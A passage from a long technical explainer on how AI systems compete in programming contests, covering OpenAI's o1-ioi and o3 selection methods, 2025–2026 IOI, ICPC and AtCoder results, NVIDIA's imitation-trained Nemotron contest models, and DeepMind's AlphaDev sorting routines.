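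OpenAI scored each program with a learned scoring function and deducted points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing public tests. It ranked the clusters by their programs' average score instead of by size, subtracting a penalty for each submission the system had already made from a cluster. This made the system more likely to try a different cluster after a failed submission. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating the whole process on tasks from earlier IOIs.

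The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. Full marks on an easy subtask also helped with harder ones. If Backspace were an IOI task, one subtask might allow only strings of up to 15 letters. The slow program would get full marks there, so its outputs on short strings must be correct. The system could then discard any candidate for the full task that gave different outputs on those strings, including the buggy program, which prints YES for "ababa" and "bb".

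### The score at IOI 2024

The system had ten hours for the six tasks, as the human contestants did.

| System | Choice of programs | Submissions per task | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Clustering and reranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | None needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, after the contest | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

Only the score of 213 came from the contest itself, and it put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added 57.

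In 2024, o1-ioi missed a gold medal mainly because its selection procedure failed to pick the best programs it had written. With 10,000 submissions per task (third row), it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. A perfect selector could have earned the same score under the normal submission limit, because it would need only one good program for each subtask. The actual procedure earned 59% of those points, compared with 43% for random selection.

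OpenAI later tested o3 on the same tasks, using a newer version than the one in the Codeforces comparison. Its training data still ended before the contest. The model wrote 1,024 programs per task from the complete task statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. People chose this rule too, but it is crude and needs no test inputs, clusters or scores, so the closest comparison among the o1-ioi results is the 156 points from random selection. With the same number of submissions and a much smaller pool of candidates, o3 scored about 240 points more, so most of the gain probably came from the model itself.

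### How much selection o3 still used

OpenAI reports that o3 does not depend on human-designed strategies for solving coding problems. But its Codeforces rating of 2724 still reflects heavy selection among candidate programs. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and the system submitted up to ten.

OpenAI lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each of the 102 problems. Readers can use these counts to work out how many problems o3 would solve with less help.

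| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One at random | about 46 |
| Ten at random | about 62 |
| Up to ten, chosen by the learned ranking | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

The ranking found a correct program for 73 of the 79 problems for which at least one had been generated. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the system submitted one of them first. A random first pick would have been correct about 0.5% of the time.

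o3 reached its rating of 2724 with a ranking model and more than a thousand attempts per problem. Its rating would be lower if it answered each problem only once. OpenAI replaced a hand-built contest procedure with a mostly learned one, but it does not explain how it trained the scoring function.

The counts also show that problems hard for people are not always hard for o3. It wrote 143 correct programs for a problem rated 3400, but only one for a problem rated 2000. The Elo formula assumes that a contestant's chances fall steadily as the problem rating rises, so it only roughly predicts which problems o3 will solve.

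Based on these results, OpenAI placed o3 among the top 200 active Codeforces participants. The model solved 72% of the problems, while the best human participants solved more than 85% in the contests they entered.

### A slow program that checks a fast one

In an example from OpenAI, o3 tested its own solution to a problem about strings. It wrote a fast program, then a second one that solves the problem by brute force. It also wrote code to compare the two programs' outputs on random strings of one to four letters. The outputs agreed every time.

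The same method would work well for Backspace. If the model ran the buggy program and the slow brute-force one on a few hundred random short strings, their outputs would soon differ, revealing that something was wrong. In RLEF, the model got feedback only from the few public tests, whereas a model that writes its own brute-force program can create as many tests as it needs.

Such a check can still miss errors if the model misunderstands the problem, because both programs may then be wrong in the same way. Agreement on four-letter strings also provides no evidence about speed on strings of 100,000 letters.

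OpenAI says o3 discovered the strategy through RL. People had designed the test generation in the o1-ioi procedure, but nobody had to build this strategy into the system around o3. RL could encourage the habit in the same way as R1-Zero's self-corrections, if responses that include such a check pass more often.

The example does not establish that RL created the strategy. Contest programmers have long used it under the name "stress testing", and explanations of it are common on the web. A model could have learned it from human text in pretraining, and RL could then have made it more frequent. Kou and colleagues found this pattern for the word "wait" in OLMo-3. To settle the question for o3, OpenAI would have to report how often the model checked its work this way before RL, and whether its training included examples of the method. OpenAI reports only that o3 "often" writes brute-force solutions,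 and does not measure how far the score would fall without them.

The paper also does not disclose the sizes of the models, the training problems, the reward, the RL algorithm or the amount of computing. It plots performance against RL training and against computing at answer time, but only for mathematics contests, not for programming. Nor does it state whether GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model. If o3 started from a better one, pretraining explains part of its 510-point lead. OpenAI's explanation that more RL made the difference is plausible, given DeepSeek's results, but the published evidence does not separate the effect of RL from other possible causes.

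The improvement extended beyond contests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems in existing software, which a model must fix by changing the code. OpenAI used no special selection procedure there, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

### Three live contests in 2025

OpenAI's next public test was the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) publicized the exhibition match against the human finalists in advance. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* describes a single problem with a ten-hour limit and at least five minutes between submissions.

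The OpenAI model led for most of the contest but came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI. According to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, he scored about 1.81 trillion points and the model about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours.

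A few weeks later, an OpenAI system entered the online track of the 2025 IOI, with the same time limit and 50-submission limit as the contestants. Only five of the 330 human participants scored higher, which put the system in the 98th percentile. A year earlier, o1-ioi had placed in the 49th. OpenAI had trained o1-ioi specially for the contest, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that the 2025 system combined several general-purpose reasoning models. The main one had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unmodified at the IOI.

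At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 wrote the correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one with its ninth submission.

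The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 minutes to a team's time, but OpenAI would still have placed first because no team solved as many problems.

Google entered an advanced version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, which solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025) calculate in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the model would have come second among the university teams.

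One of them was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to send liquid through a network of ducts so that every reservoir fills as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini assigned each reservoir a priority. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. Gemini then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the original problem into a search for the priorities that restrict the flow most. A graph of the flow against the priorities is shaped like a bowl, so Gemini could find the lowest point by repeatedly narrowing the range that contained it.

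This was more than any team managed in five hours, but people must already have had a solution, since the ICPC needs one to prepare the tests. University teams also solved both of the problems that Gemini failed to solve, so it was not simply better than the students.

### First place in both divisions in 2026

AtCoder chose 12 people for each division of its 2026 finals based on their 2025 results. OpenAI sponsored the event, as it had the year before, and this time it entered both divisions.

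The heuristic division came first. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes a contest with a single problem over two days. The final ranking depended on new inputs that contestants had not seen, so a program fitted too closely to the provisional tests would lose points. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers picked a problem they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

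The algorithm division, which requires exact solutions, followed the next day. OpenAI had not entered it in 2025, when its models were not yet good enough. This time its system solved all five problems in a seven-hour contest. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human finalist, tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

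| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human finalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved late in the contest | Not solved |

The point values come from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. The last column follows from them because no finalist solved C or E, and scoring 4,300 points without those two requires solving A, B and D.

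None of the 12 finalists solved Problem C, but the system solved it with little trouble. It made several failed attempts on D and E in the first two hours. Psyho saw this as a change from earlier systems, which he thought either solved a problem quickly or could not solve it at all. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests, the system usually solved every problem in under an hour.

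Minaiev described the system as a model with a small program around it that makes the model use more computing power when it answers. The model had no internet access and was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

Of the contests so far, the AtCoder match is the best test of whether an AI system can beat the top human programmers. The IOI and the ICPC are for students, whereas AtCoder's finalists were among the strongest contestants of any age. AtCoder also announced the match in advance, so OpenAI could not have hidden a loss.

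ICPC has no result for 2026 yet. The finals were planned for November 15 to 20 in Dubai, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for April 4 to 9, 2027.

### Equal time, unequal computing

When companies say their systems competed under the same conditions as people, they mean the same problems, time limit and number of submissions, but not the same computing power. A finalist at AtCoder works alone, while a company can run hundreds of attempts at every problem from the first minute. Google's system at the ICPC used several agents that each proposed solutions, ran tests and built on one another's attempts. OpenAI calls parallel thinking an innate advantage, so it used the speed of human contestants to estimate o3's rating. The rating would have been higher with o3's actual speed on a large cluster.

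The contest rules can increase this advantage. In AtCoder's algorithm division, contestants learn during the contest whether a program is correct. A wrong submission adds a five-minute penalty, which is used only to break ties between equal scores. A system with many candidate programs can therefore use the official judge to help choose among them, with almost no effect on its rank. A person can also submit repeatedly, but takes much longer to write another serious attempt. OpenAI has not disclosed how many candidates its system wrote in 2026.

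Whether this makes the contest unfair depends on what the result is used for. Someone who only needs a correct program may not care how many attempts the model made, but anyone comparing the model's ability with a person's needs to know. The number of attempts made a large difference to o3's results on Codeforces.

Cost is another way to compare contest systems, though companies seldom publish it. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, built on several existing models, won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, with computing that cost about $1,300. Sakana AI reports that the agent found a better algorithm than the one the problem-setters had in mind. The company credits heavy use of computing at answer time, so the win owed much to search with models that other companies had trained.

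The objection about computing has weakened since then. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests 46 models on 18 tasks from three years of the IOI. Each model works as a coding agent without internet access. It can run the public examples and any tests it writes, but it gets no verdicts from the official tests and must submit one final program. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were the two models with perfect scores.

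Gemini 4 Argon took an average of 24 minutes per task and cost $5.31, while GPT-6 Astra took 32 minutes and cost $6.50. At those rates, either model could do six tasks one after another in little more than three hours for less than $40. Contestants have ten hours. The models are unlikely to have memorized the solutions, because the IOI released the 2026 tasks after the developers had trained them. In 2024, o1-ioi needed thousands of programs and 50 submissions per task to score 213 out of 600.

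The Vals AI results do not come from a live contest, and IOI tasks are easier than those at the AtCoder finals. OpenAI's system may well have needed much more computing for problems D and E. But on IOI tasks, the models no longer need many parallel attempts or the judge's verdicts to get full marks.

### What the wins reveal about training

None of these wins shows how much RL contributed. Lin and Cheng credit Gemini's result to advances in pretraining, post-training, RL, multi-step reasoning and parallel thinking, but they don't measure any of these separately. They note that the ICPC confirmed only that the submitted programs were complete and accepted, and did not examine the system or the model. OpenAI has given even less detail about its 2025 and 2026 systems.

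Press reports sometimes differ on what OpenAI entered. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* describes the model in the 2025 AtCoder final as specially adapted, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not train its systems for particular competitions. A model can be general-purpose and still have been trained on a very large number of contest problems. Minaiev, for example, helped prepare the data for OpenAI's 2025 paper.

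The contribution of RL is clearest in the earlier comparison between o1 and o1-ioi. OpenAI continued training the same model and its rating rose by 134 points, but the training problems changed along with the amount of RL. The much larger rise to o3 combines more RL with a learned ranking and possibly a different base model. No comparison with and without RL has been published for the systems that won in 2025 and 2026. A winning score alone doesn't show that a system's specialized training included RL. At the 2026 IOI, a system from NVIDIA scored 535.4 points to the best contestant's 498.27, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that its model's specialized training consisted of imitation alone.

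## NVIDIA at IOI 2026: beating the top human score with a model trained by imitation

NVIDIA's largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA prepared it for programming contests with supervised fine-tuning alone, using solutions written by another AI model. The resulting model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, powered the system that outscored every contestant at the 2026 IOI.

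A model can apparently outscore the best human contestants without any RL on contest problems, which complicates the contrast between imitation and RL. But test results still shaped the system in less visible ways, before the fine-tuning and during the contest.

### The contest run

The IOI took place in Tashkent in August 2026, with 375 participants from 92 countries and territories, according to Zhong's *IOI 2026*. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the top scorer was Xu Qiwen of China, with 498.27 points. NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system worked under the same time and submission limits as the contestants and, like them, had no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, 37 points more than Xu and 174 above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12.

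The IOI did not supervise this unofficial run or include its score in the rankings. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, so only its time and submission limits matched those of the human contestants.

Ginsburg also reports five later runs on the same problems with a simpler version of the procedure. They averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The system would therefore usually have beaten Xu, though the weakest run fell about three points short.

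### What the model imitated

NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online platforms. For each problem, a "teacher" model wrote reasoning traces containing all its working and the final program, and Ultra-CC learned to imitate them. The teacher wrote more traces for harder problems. In some examples, the teacher had to improve an earlier solution, as Ultra-CC does in a contest.

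DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the teacher for the general version of Ultra-CC and supplied 477,642 traces. Before the contest, NVIDIA compared it with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the previous year's IOI problems. The table shows the share of the 600 points that each model earned with one program per problem. The finished Nemotron 3 Ultra earned 45.5%.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Ultra-CC after imitating it |
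|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 59.4% |

Changing the teacher raised the student's score by almost nine points, so NVIDIA used GLM-5.2's traces for the contest model. Neither student matched its teacher here. On LiveCodeBench Pro, however, a smaller NVIDIA model scored 70.7% after imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 69.5%.

### Where test results entered the training

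NVIDIA vetted each problem by running known solutions against its tests, and kept the problem only if the correct solutions got the expected score and the wrong ones failed. It also ran programs written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, to find faulty tests and missing files.

This does not show that the traces were correct. Ginsburg does not say whether NVIDIA discarded traces whose programs failed the tests, and the company has done so in some related work but not all. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only traces with correct programs wherever they had tests, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a set of contest solutions from which NVIDIA removed only programs that did not compile. Ultra-CC may therefore have learned from some wrong solutions.

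The teachers themselves had probably learned from test results. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as coding and mathematics, each by imitation and then by GRPO. It then trained a single model to combine their skills. DeepSeek had used tests to reward programming in R1, and it probably did so again. Less is known about GLM-5.2, the teacher that mattered for the contest. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its specific training methods as undisclosed, but notes that earlier GLM models learned through GRPO.

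The evidence is strongest for the model NVIDIA started from. Nemotron 3 Ultra had gone through a stage of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks that included code. In RLVR, the reward comes from a checker or a similar test of the answer. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models as teachers for the main one. Ultra-CC began as a copy of what Ginsburg calls the "RLVR-teacher".

That label could refer to the general reasoning teacher, the competitive coding teacher, which had further RL on about 3,500 contest problems, or the model taken directly from the RLVR stage, which also served as a teacher. All three had already been through RL that included code, so "imitation alone" describes only Ultra-CC's specialization for contests.

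The starting point also makes it harder to measure what imitation added. The rise from 45.5% to 50.7% compares Ultra-CC with the finished Nemotron 3 Ultra, not with the teacher it started from. On LiveCodeBench, the relevant teacher scored 92.4%, while the main model scored 89.0% after learning from the teachers. If NVIDIA started from a teacher that was already better at contests, imitation may have added less than five points.

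### GenCorrect: five rounds with the judge's scores

During a contest, the system uses a procedure called GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system compiles them and chooses ten to submit. To make the ten varied, it starts with one program and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already picked, until it has ten, judging similarity by the short runs of tokens that programs share. It then groups the remaining programs around these ten and submits one from each group, favouring code that looks complete. Within a round, the system doesn't test whether the programs give correct answers before submitting them.

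The official judge then returns a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model sees several earlier programs, their scores, and the best score so far on each subtask. It must choose one subtask that still lacks full marks and write a program for it. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50.

If Backspace were an IOI task, the slow program might get full marks for the short strings in the first round, and the prompt would then steer the model towards a faster method for the long ones. RLEF's models also revised their programs after feedback, but that feedback came from the public tests. GenCorrect's feedback is the official scores on the hidden tests, and human contestants see those scores too.

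On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of Ultra-CC averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. It improved less on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, from 9.0 solved to 9.6, with no gain after the second round. Ginsburg suggests that the ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less feedback than subtask scores do.

For the live contest, NVIDIA had the model write 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200. The model also wrote test generators, validators and a scoring script, which the system used to pick the final ten programs, much as o1-ioi had done. To write so many programs in time, NVIDIA stored the model's parameters at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%.

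### The smaller model, stage by stage

NVIDIA also trained Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Unlike Ultra-CC, it was trained with RL on contest problems after fine-tuning, so its scores show how much each stage contributed. The gold-medal threshold at the 2025 IOI was 438.3.

| Stage | Score at IOI 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, before specialization | 130 | |
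| Fine-tuning on 1.2 million traces | 280 | 150 |
| RL on contest problems | 291 | 11 |
| GenCorrect, first round | 360.6 | about 70 |
| GenCorrect, four more rounds | 468.2 | 107.6 |

The first three scores are for one program per problem. Fine-tuning added almost 14 times as many points as RL, and GenCorrect added more than both together. The first round of GenCorrect uses no feedback, so its 70 points come from submitting ten varied programs and keeping the best score on each subtask. The later rounds use feedback, but also up to 800 more programs and 40 more submissions, so their gain cannot be attributed to feedback alone.

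The small gain from RL is weak evidence of what RL can do, because the training was so short. The model trained on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA kept the version from step 39, after about 40,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. NVIDIA's fine-tuning, by contrast, went through the 1.2 million traces three times.

Ginsburg gives two other reasons for the modest gain. The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, and a single verdict may be the only feedback on an attempt of 255,000 tokens.

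In another experiment, NVIDIA applied RL to the small model without the fine-tuning. Over 30 steps, its score rose from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points, while the fine-tuned model's score rose from 46.7% to 48.7%. Thirty steps of RL therefore did not replace fine-tuning, though they raised the score at least as much without fine-tuning as with it. Ginsburg attributes the advantage of fine-tuning to the strength of the teachers. The model that scored 130 points had also already had some RL, since NVIDIA used RL in the general training of Nemotron-3-Nano.

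### GenCluster: gold by selection

Some of the same researchers had reached the gold threshold at the 2025 IOI without training a model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask. Their selection procedure, GenCluster, runs these on 100 generated inputs and groups the programs that give identical outputs, as AlphaCode and o1-ioi did.

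GenCluster then holds a tournament among the groups, each represented by its program with the longest reasoning. Each representative plays ten matches against others, and in each match gpt-oss-120b reads the two programs and picks the better one. GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins, taking the subtasks in the same order as o1-ioi.

| Choice of 50 submissions per problem | Score at IOI 2025 |
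|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| GenCluster with random representatives | 406.49 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

All five rows draw on the same pool of programs, so the 147-point difference between random choice and GenCluster comes entirely from better selection. Starting with the largest groups, which had worked best for AlphaCode, did no better than random choice, possibly because many programs make the same mistake on very hard problems. In the Backspace example, the buggy program is five times as common as the correct one, so its group would come first.

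Selection works only if there are good programs to choose from, and 5,000 per subtask is a lot. With only 50, the score was 332.27. Nano-CC scored 468 using GenCorrect with at most 1,000 programs per problem, although it was also the better model on single attempts.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: RL and distillation

Yang and colleagues' Nemotron-Cascade 2 comes from the same pretrained model as Nano-CC and is the same size, but went through much more RL. It was first trained to imitate traces from gpt-oss-120b, including several million for contest problems. It then went through a series of RL stages for skills such as following instructions and handling long documents. The coding stage used the 3,500 problems left after the researchers removed those that gpt-oss-120b solved in all eight attempts. Only fully correct programs earned a reward, which was meant to discourage the model from exploiting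 the reward.

Between the RL stages, the model also learned by on-policy distillation, which lies between imitation and RL. As in RL, the student writes the answer. A teacher then judges every token, and the advantage of token t is

log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.4. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one score for the whole answer. In a test on mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that this method raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, and none of them specialized in code.

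Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI problems, less than a point above the gold threshold. It also relied on repeated attempts. For each subtask, it wrote 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds and received the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions.

Ginsburg's comparison removes the effect of these procedures by using one program per problem. Nemotron-Cascade 2 earned 37.2% of the points, and Nano-CC earned 46.7% after fine-tuning but before its RL on contest problems. The difference between their teachers may explain much of the gap, since gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3%. But the comparison is loose, because Yang and colleagues were training a general assistant, while NVIDIA built Nano-CC for contests.

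On-policy distillation also has a weakness that ordinary imitation lacks. When NVIDIA used it to pass its specialists' skills to Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified but only 32% on LiveCodeBench. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that results are weak on reasoning tasks because the teacher can only judge what the student writes, so it gives little help with reasoning that the student rarely tries. A student that imitates the teacher's own traces sees such reasoning in full.

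### Copying a machine and copying people

Ultra-CC probably learned from the traces much of what its teachers had learned through RL, as smaller models did from R1's outputs. DeepSeek and Z.ai had already paid for that RL training, so NVIDIA did not have to repeat it. Ultra-CC's success therefore does not show that imitating people would have worked as well.

The result does show that a model trained by imitation can finish above the middle of the field, where AlphaCode finished. The examples it learns from matter a great deal. AlphaCode's human programs came without the reasoning behind them, whereas GLM-5.2 wrote an average of about 86,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 IOI problems, most of it presumably reasoning. Few people would write out their reasoning at that length for one problem, let alone thousands. A teacher model can also produce extra solutions to the hardest problems, which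 have the fewest solutions in contest archives.

A machine's solutions may also be easier to imitate. One teacher model probably writes code more uniformly than thousands of programmers do, and Joshi and colleagues expect imitation to work well when the examples are uniform.

No one has tested any of these differences separately from the others, or from the large improvement in pretrained models since AlphaCode. NVIDIA could run part of such a test, because it collected reference solutions along with its 22,000 problems. It could train one copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra on those solutions and another on GLM-5.2's programs with the reasoning removed. Comparing both with Ultra-CC would show how much of the benefit came from GLM-5.2's programs and how much from its reasoning.

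## AlphaDev (2023): short routines found without copying human code

AlphaDev, which DeepMind presented in June 2023, learned to write very short programs from a checker's scores. Engineers added routines based on its results to a widely used C++ library. Unlike the contest systems, AlphaDev used no language model, which makes it the clearest example of optimizing programs against a checker.

### Board games without human players

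DeepMind had already shown with board games that a system could learn without human examples. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating the moves of strong human players. A year later, AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started by playing at random against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games, which made it better at predicting human moves but a weaker player than the self-taught network. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

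In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned programming into a single-player game so that they could use AlphaZero's method. The programs are in assembly language, which consists of the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. AlphaDev adds one instruction per turn. A checker then runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. The reward depends on the program's correctness and speed, with the number of instructions sometimes used as a proxy for speed.

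AlphaDev chooses each instruction with a tree search that tries out possible continuations. A neural network guides the search by giving promising instructions higher probabilities and predicting the final reward. Training then moves these probabilities towards the choices that the search explored most, so the network still learns by imitation, but from its own search instead of from people. For example, if the network gave an instruction a probability of 10% but the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises that probability.

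AlphaDev also predicted each program's running time, so it had to time fewer than 0.002% of its programs on real machines. Training took at most two days.

AlphaDev still used some human knowledge. Mankowitz and colleagues ruled out illegal instructions and some wasteful ones, such as two comparisons in a row. They also guided the search with correct but inefficient programs for the routines that sort six to eight numbers, but not for those that sort three to five.

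### The instruction AlphaDev removed

The best human routine for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. Both load the numbers A, B and C from memory into registers, the processor's own storage slots, and write them back in order. That takes six instructions. The other 12 in the human routine make up three compare-and-swap steps of four instructions each:

1. Compare B and C. Call the smaller one *low* and the larger one *high*.
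2. Compare A and *high*. Call the smaller one *mid*. The larger one is the largest of the three numbers.
3. Compare *low* and *mid*. The smaller one is the smallest of the three numbers, and the larger one goes in the middle.

Each step starts by copying a number into a spare register, because the swap might otherwise overwrite it. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) marks the copy at the start of step 3 as the instruction that AlphaDev made unnecessary. That copy puts *mid* into the register that will hold the smallest number. A later instruction replaces *mid* with *low* unless *mid* is smaller.

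Without the copy, that register still contains A from step 2. There are two cases:

- If *low* is smaller than or equal to *mid*, the later instruction overwrites the register with *low*, so it doesn't matter what was there before.
- If *mid* is smaller than *low*, it is also smaller than *high*, because *low* is never larger than *high*. But *mid* is the smaller of A and *high*, so it must be A, and the register already contains the right number.

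For the input 3, 1, 2, *low* is 1, and *high* and *mid* are both 2. The register contains 3, which the routine replaces with 1. For the input 1, 3, 2, *low* is 2 and *mid* is 1, and the register already contains 1. Mankowitz and colleagues describe the same saving as computing min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), where B and C are already in order.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) later turned this discovery into a general rule in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*. They show that the instructions AlphaDev saved in its fixed-length routines were all copies of this kind. For each compare-and-swap step, their method uses a logic solver to check whether the spare register already contains the right number whenever no swap takes place. They applied it to routines for up to 128 numbers, whereas AlphaDev had stopped at eight.

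### Speed gains in the C++ library

DeepMind's Marco Gelmi submitted the new routines in January 2022 to libc++, the C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. They became part of the library that April (Klauser 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*). Mankowitz and colleagues call this the first change to these routines in over a decade. The library contains a C++ translation of AlphaDev's assembly code. For sorting five numbers, DeepMind translated a 43-instruction program instead of the shortest, 42-instruction one because the longer program gave more efficient C++.

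The table shows how much the running time changed in DeepMind's tests on three types of processor. The first three columns of results are for 32-bit whole numbers, and the last is for numbers with a fractional part.

| Numbers to sort | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 | Intel Skylake, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% | −61% |
| 4 | −64% | −58% | −70% | −69% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% | −71% |
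| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change | +1.2% |

Sorting speeds up much less for long lists because the library splits them and uses the short routines only on the smallest pieces. On the Intel processor, sorting long lists of fractional numbers became slightly slower.

Most of the improvement for short lists came not from the missing instruction but from avoiding the branches in the library's old routines, a technique that people already knew. A branch is a point where the processor has to predict what to do next, and it loses time if the prediction is wrong. AlphaDev's routine for four numbers has 28 instructions, the same as the best human one, yet it took 58% to 70% less time than the library's old routine.

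Removing the copy may save no time on some processors. A programmer who posts as zeux (2023) tested the last two steps of the three-number routine on an AMD chip and found that they took the same number of cycles with or without the copy. Modern processors can often carry out such copies by relabeling their registers.

AlphaDev made larger changes to routines for lists of varying length. The human routine for up to four numbers checks the length and then runs a separate routine for two, three or four. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers if there are more than two, then inserts the fourth if there is one. It took about 5% less time than the human version. AlphaDev also found a routine for decoding a common data format. This routine was about three times as fast as the human one on single values, although its 80 test inputs covered only common cases.

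### Why AlphaDev could start from nothing

Random attempts at a sorting program almost never work either. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) counts about 10²⁰ possible programs of 11 instructions, the length of AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers, not counting its six memory-access instructions. Only a few tens of thousands of these programs sort correctly, so a system rewarded only for complete success would have almost no chance of earning its first reward. AlphaDev could learn because the task has three helpful properties.

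First, AlphaDev builds each program from a small set of instructions, and the program is at most a few dozen steps long.

Second, the checker can test every case that matters. A program that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way on 1, 2, 3 as on 10, 20, 30. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, including ties, so a program that passes all 13 is correct for every input. The count grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 545,835 for eight, so DeepMind tested the longer routines only on lists of zeros and ones. This test is enough for standard sorting networks but not for assembly programs in general. Mankowitz and colleagues give an example of a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They had to restrict the allowed instructions to make the shorter test reliable.

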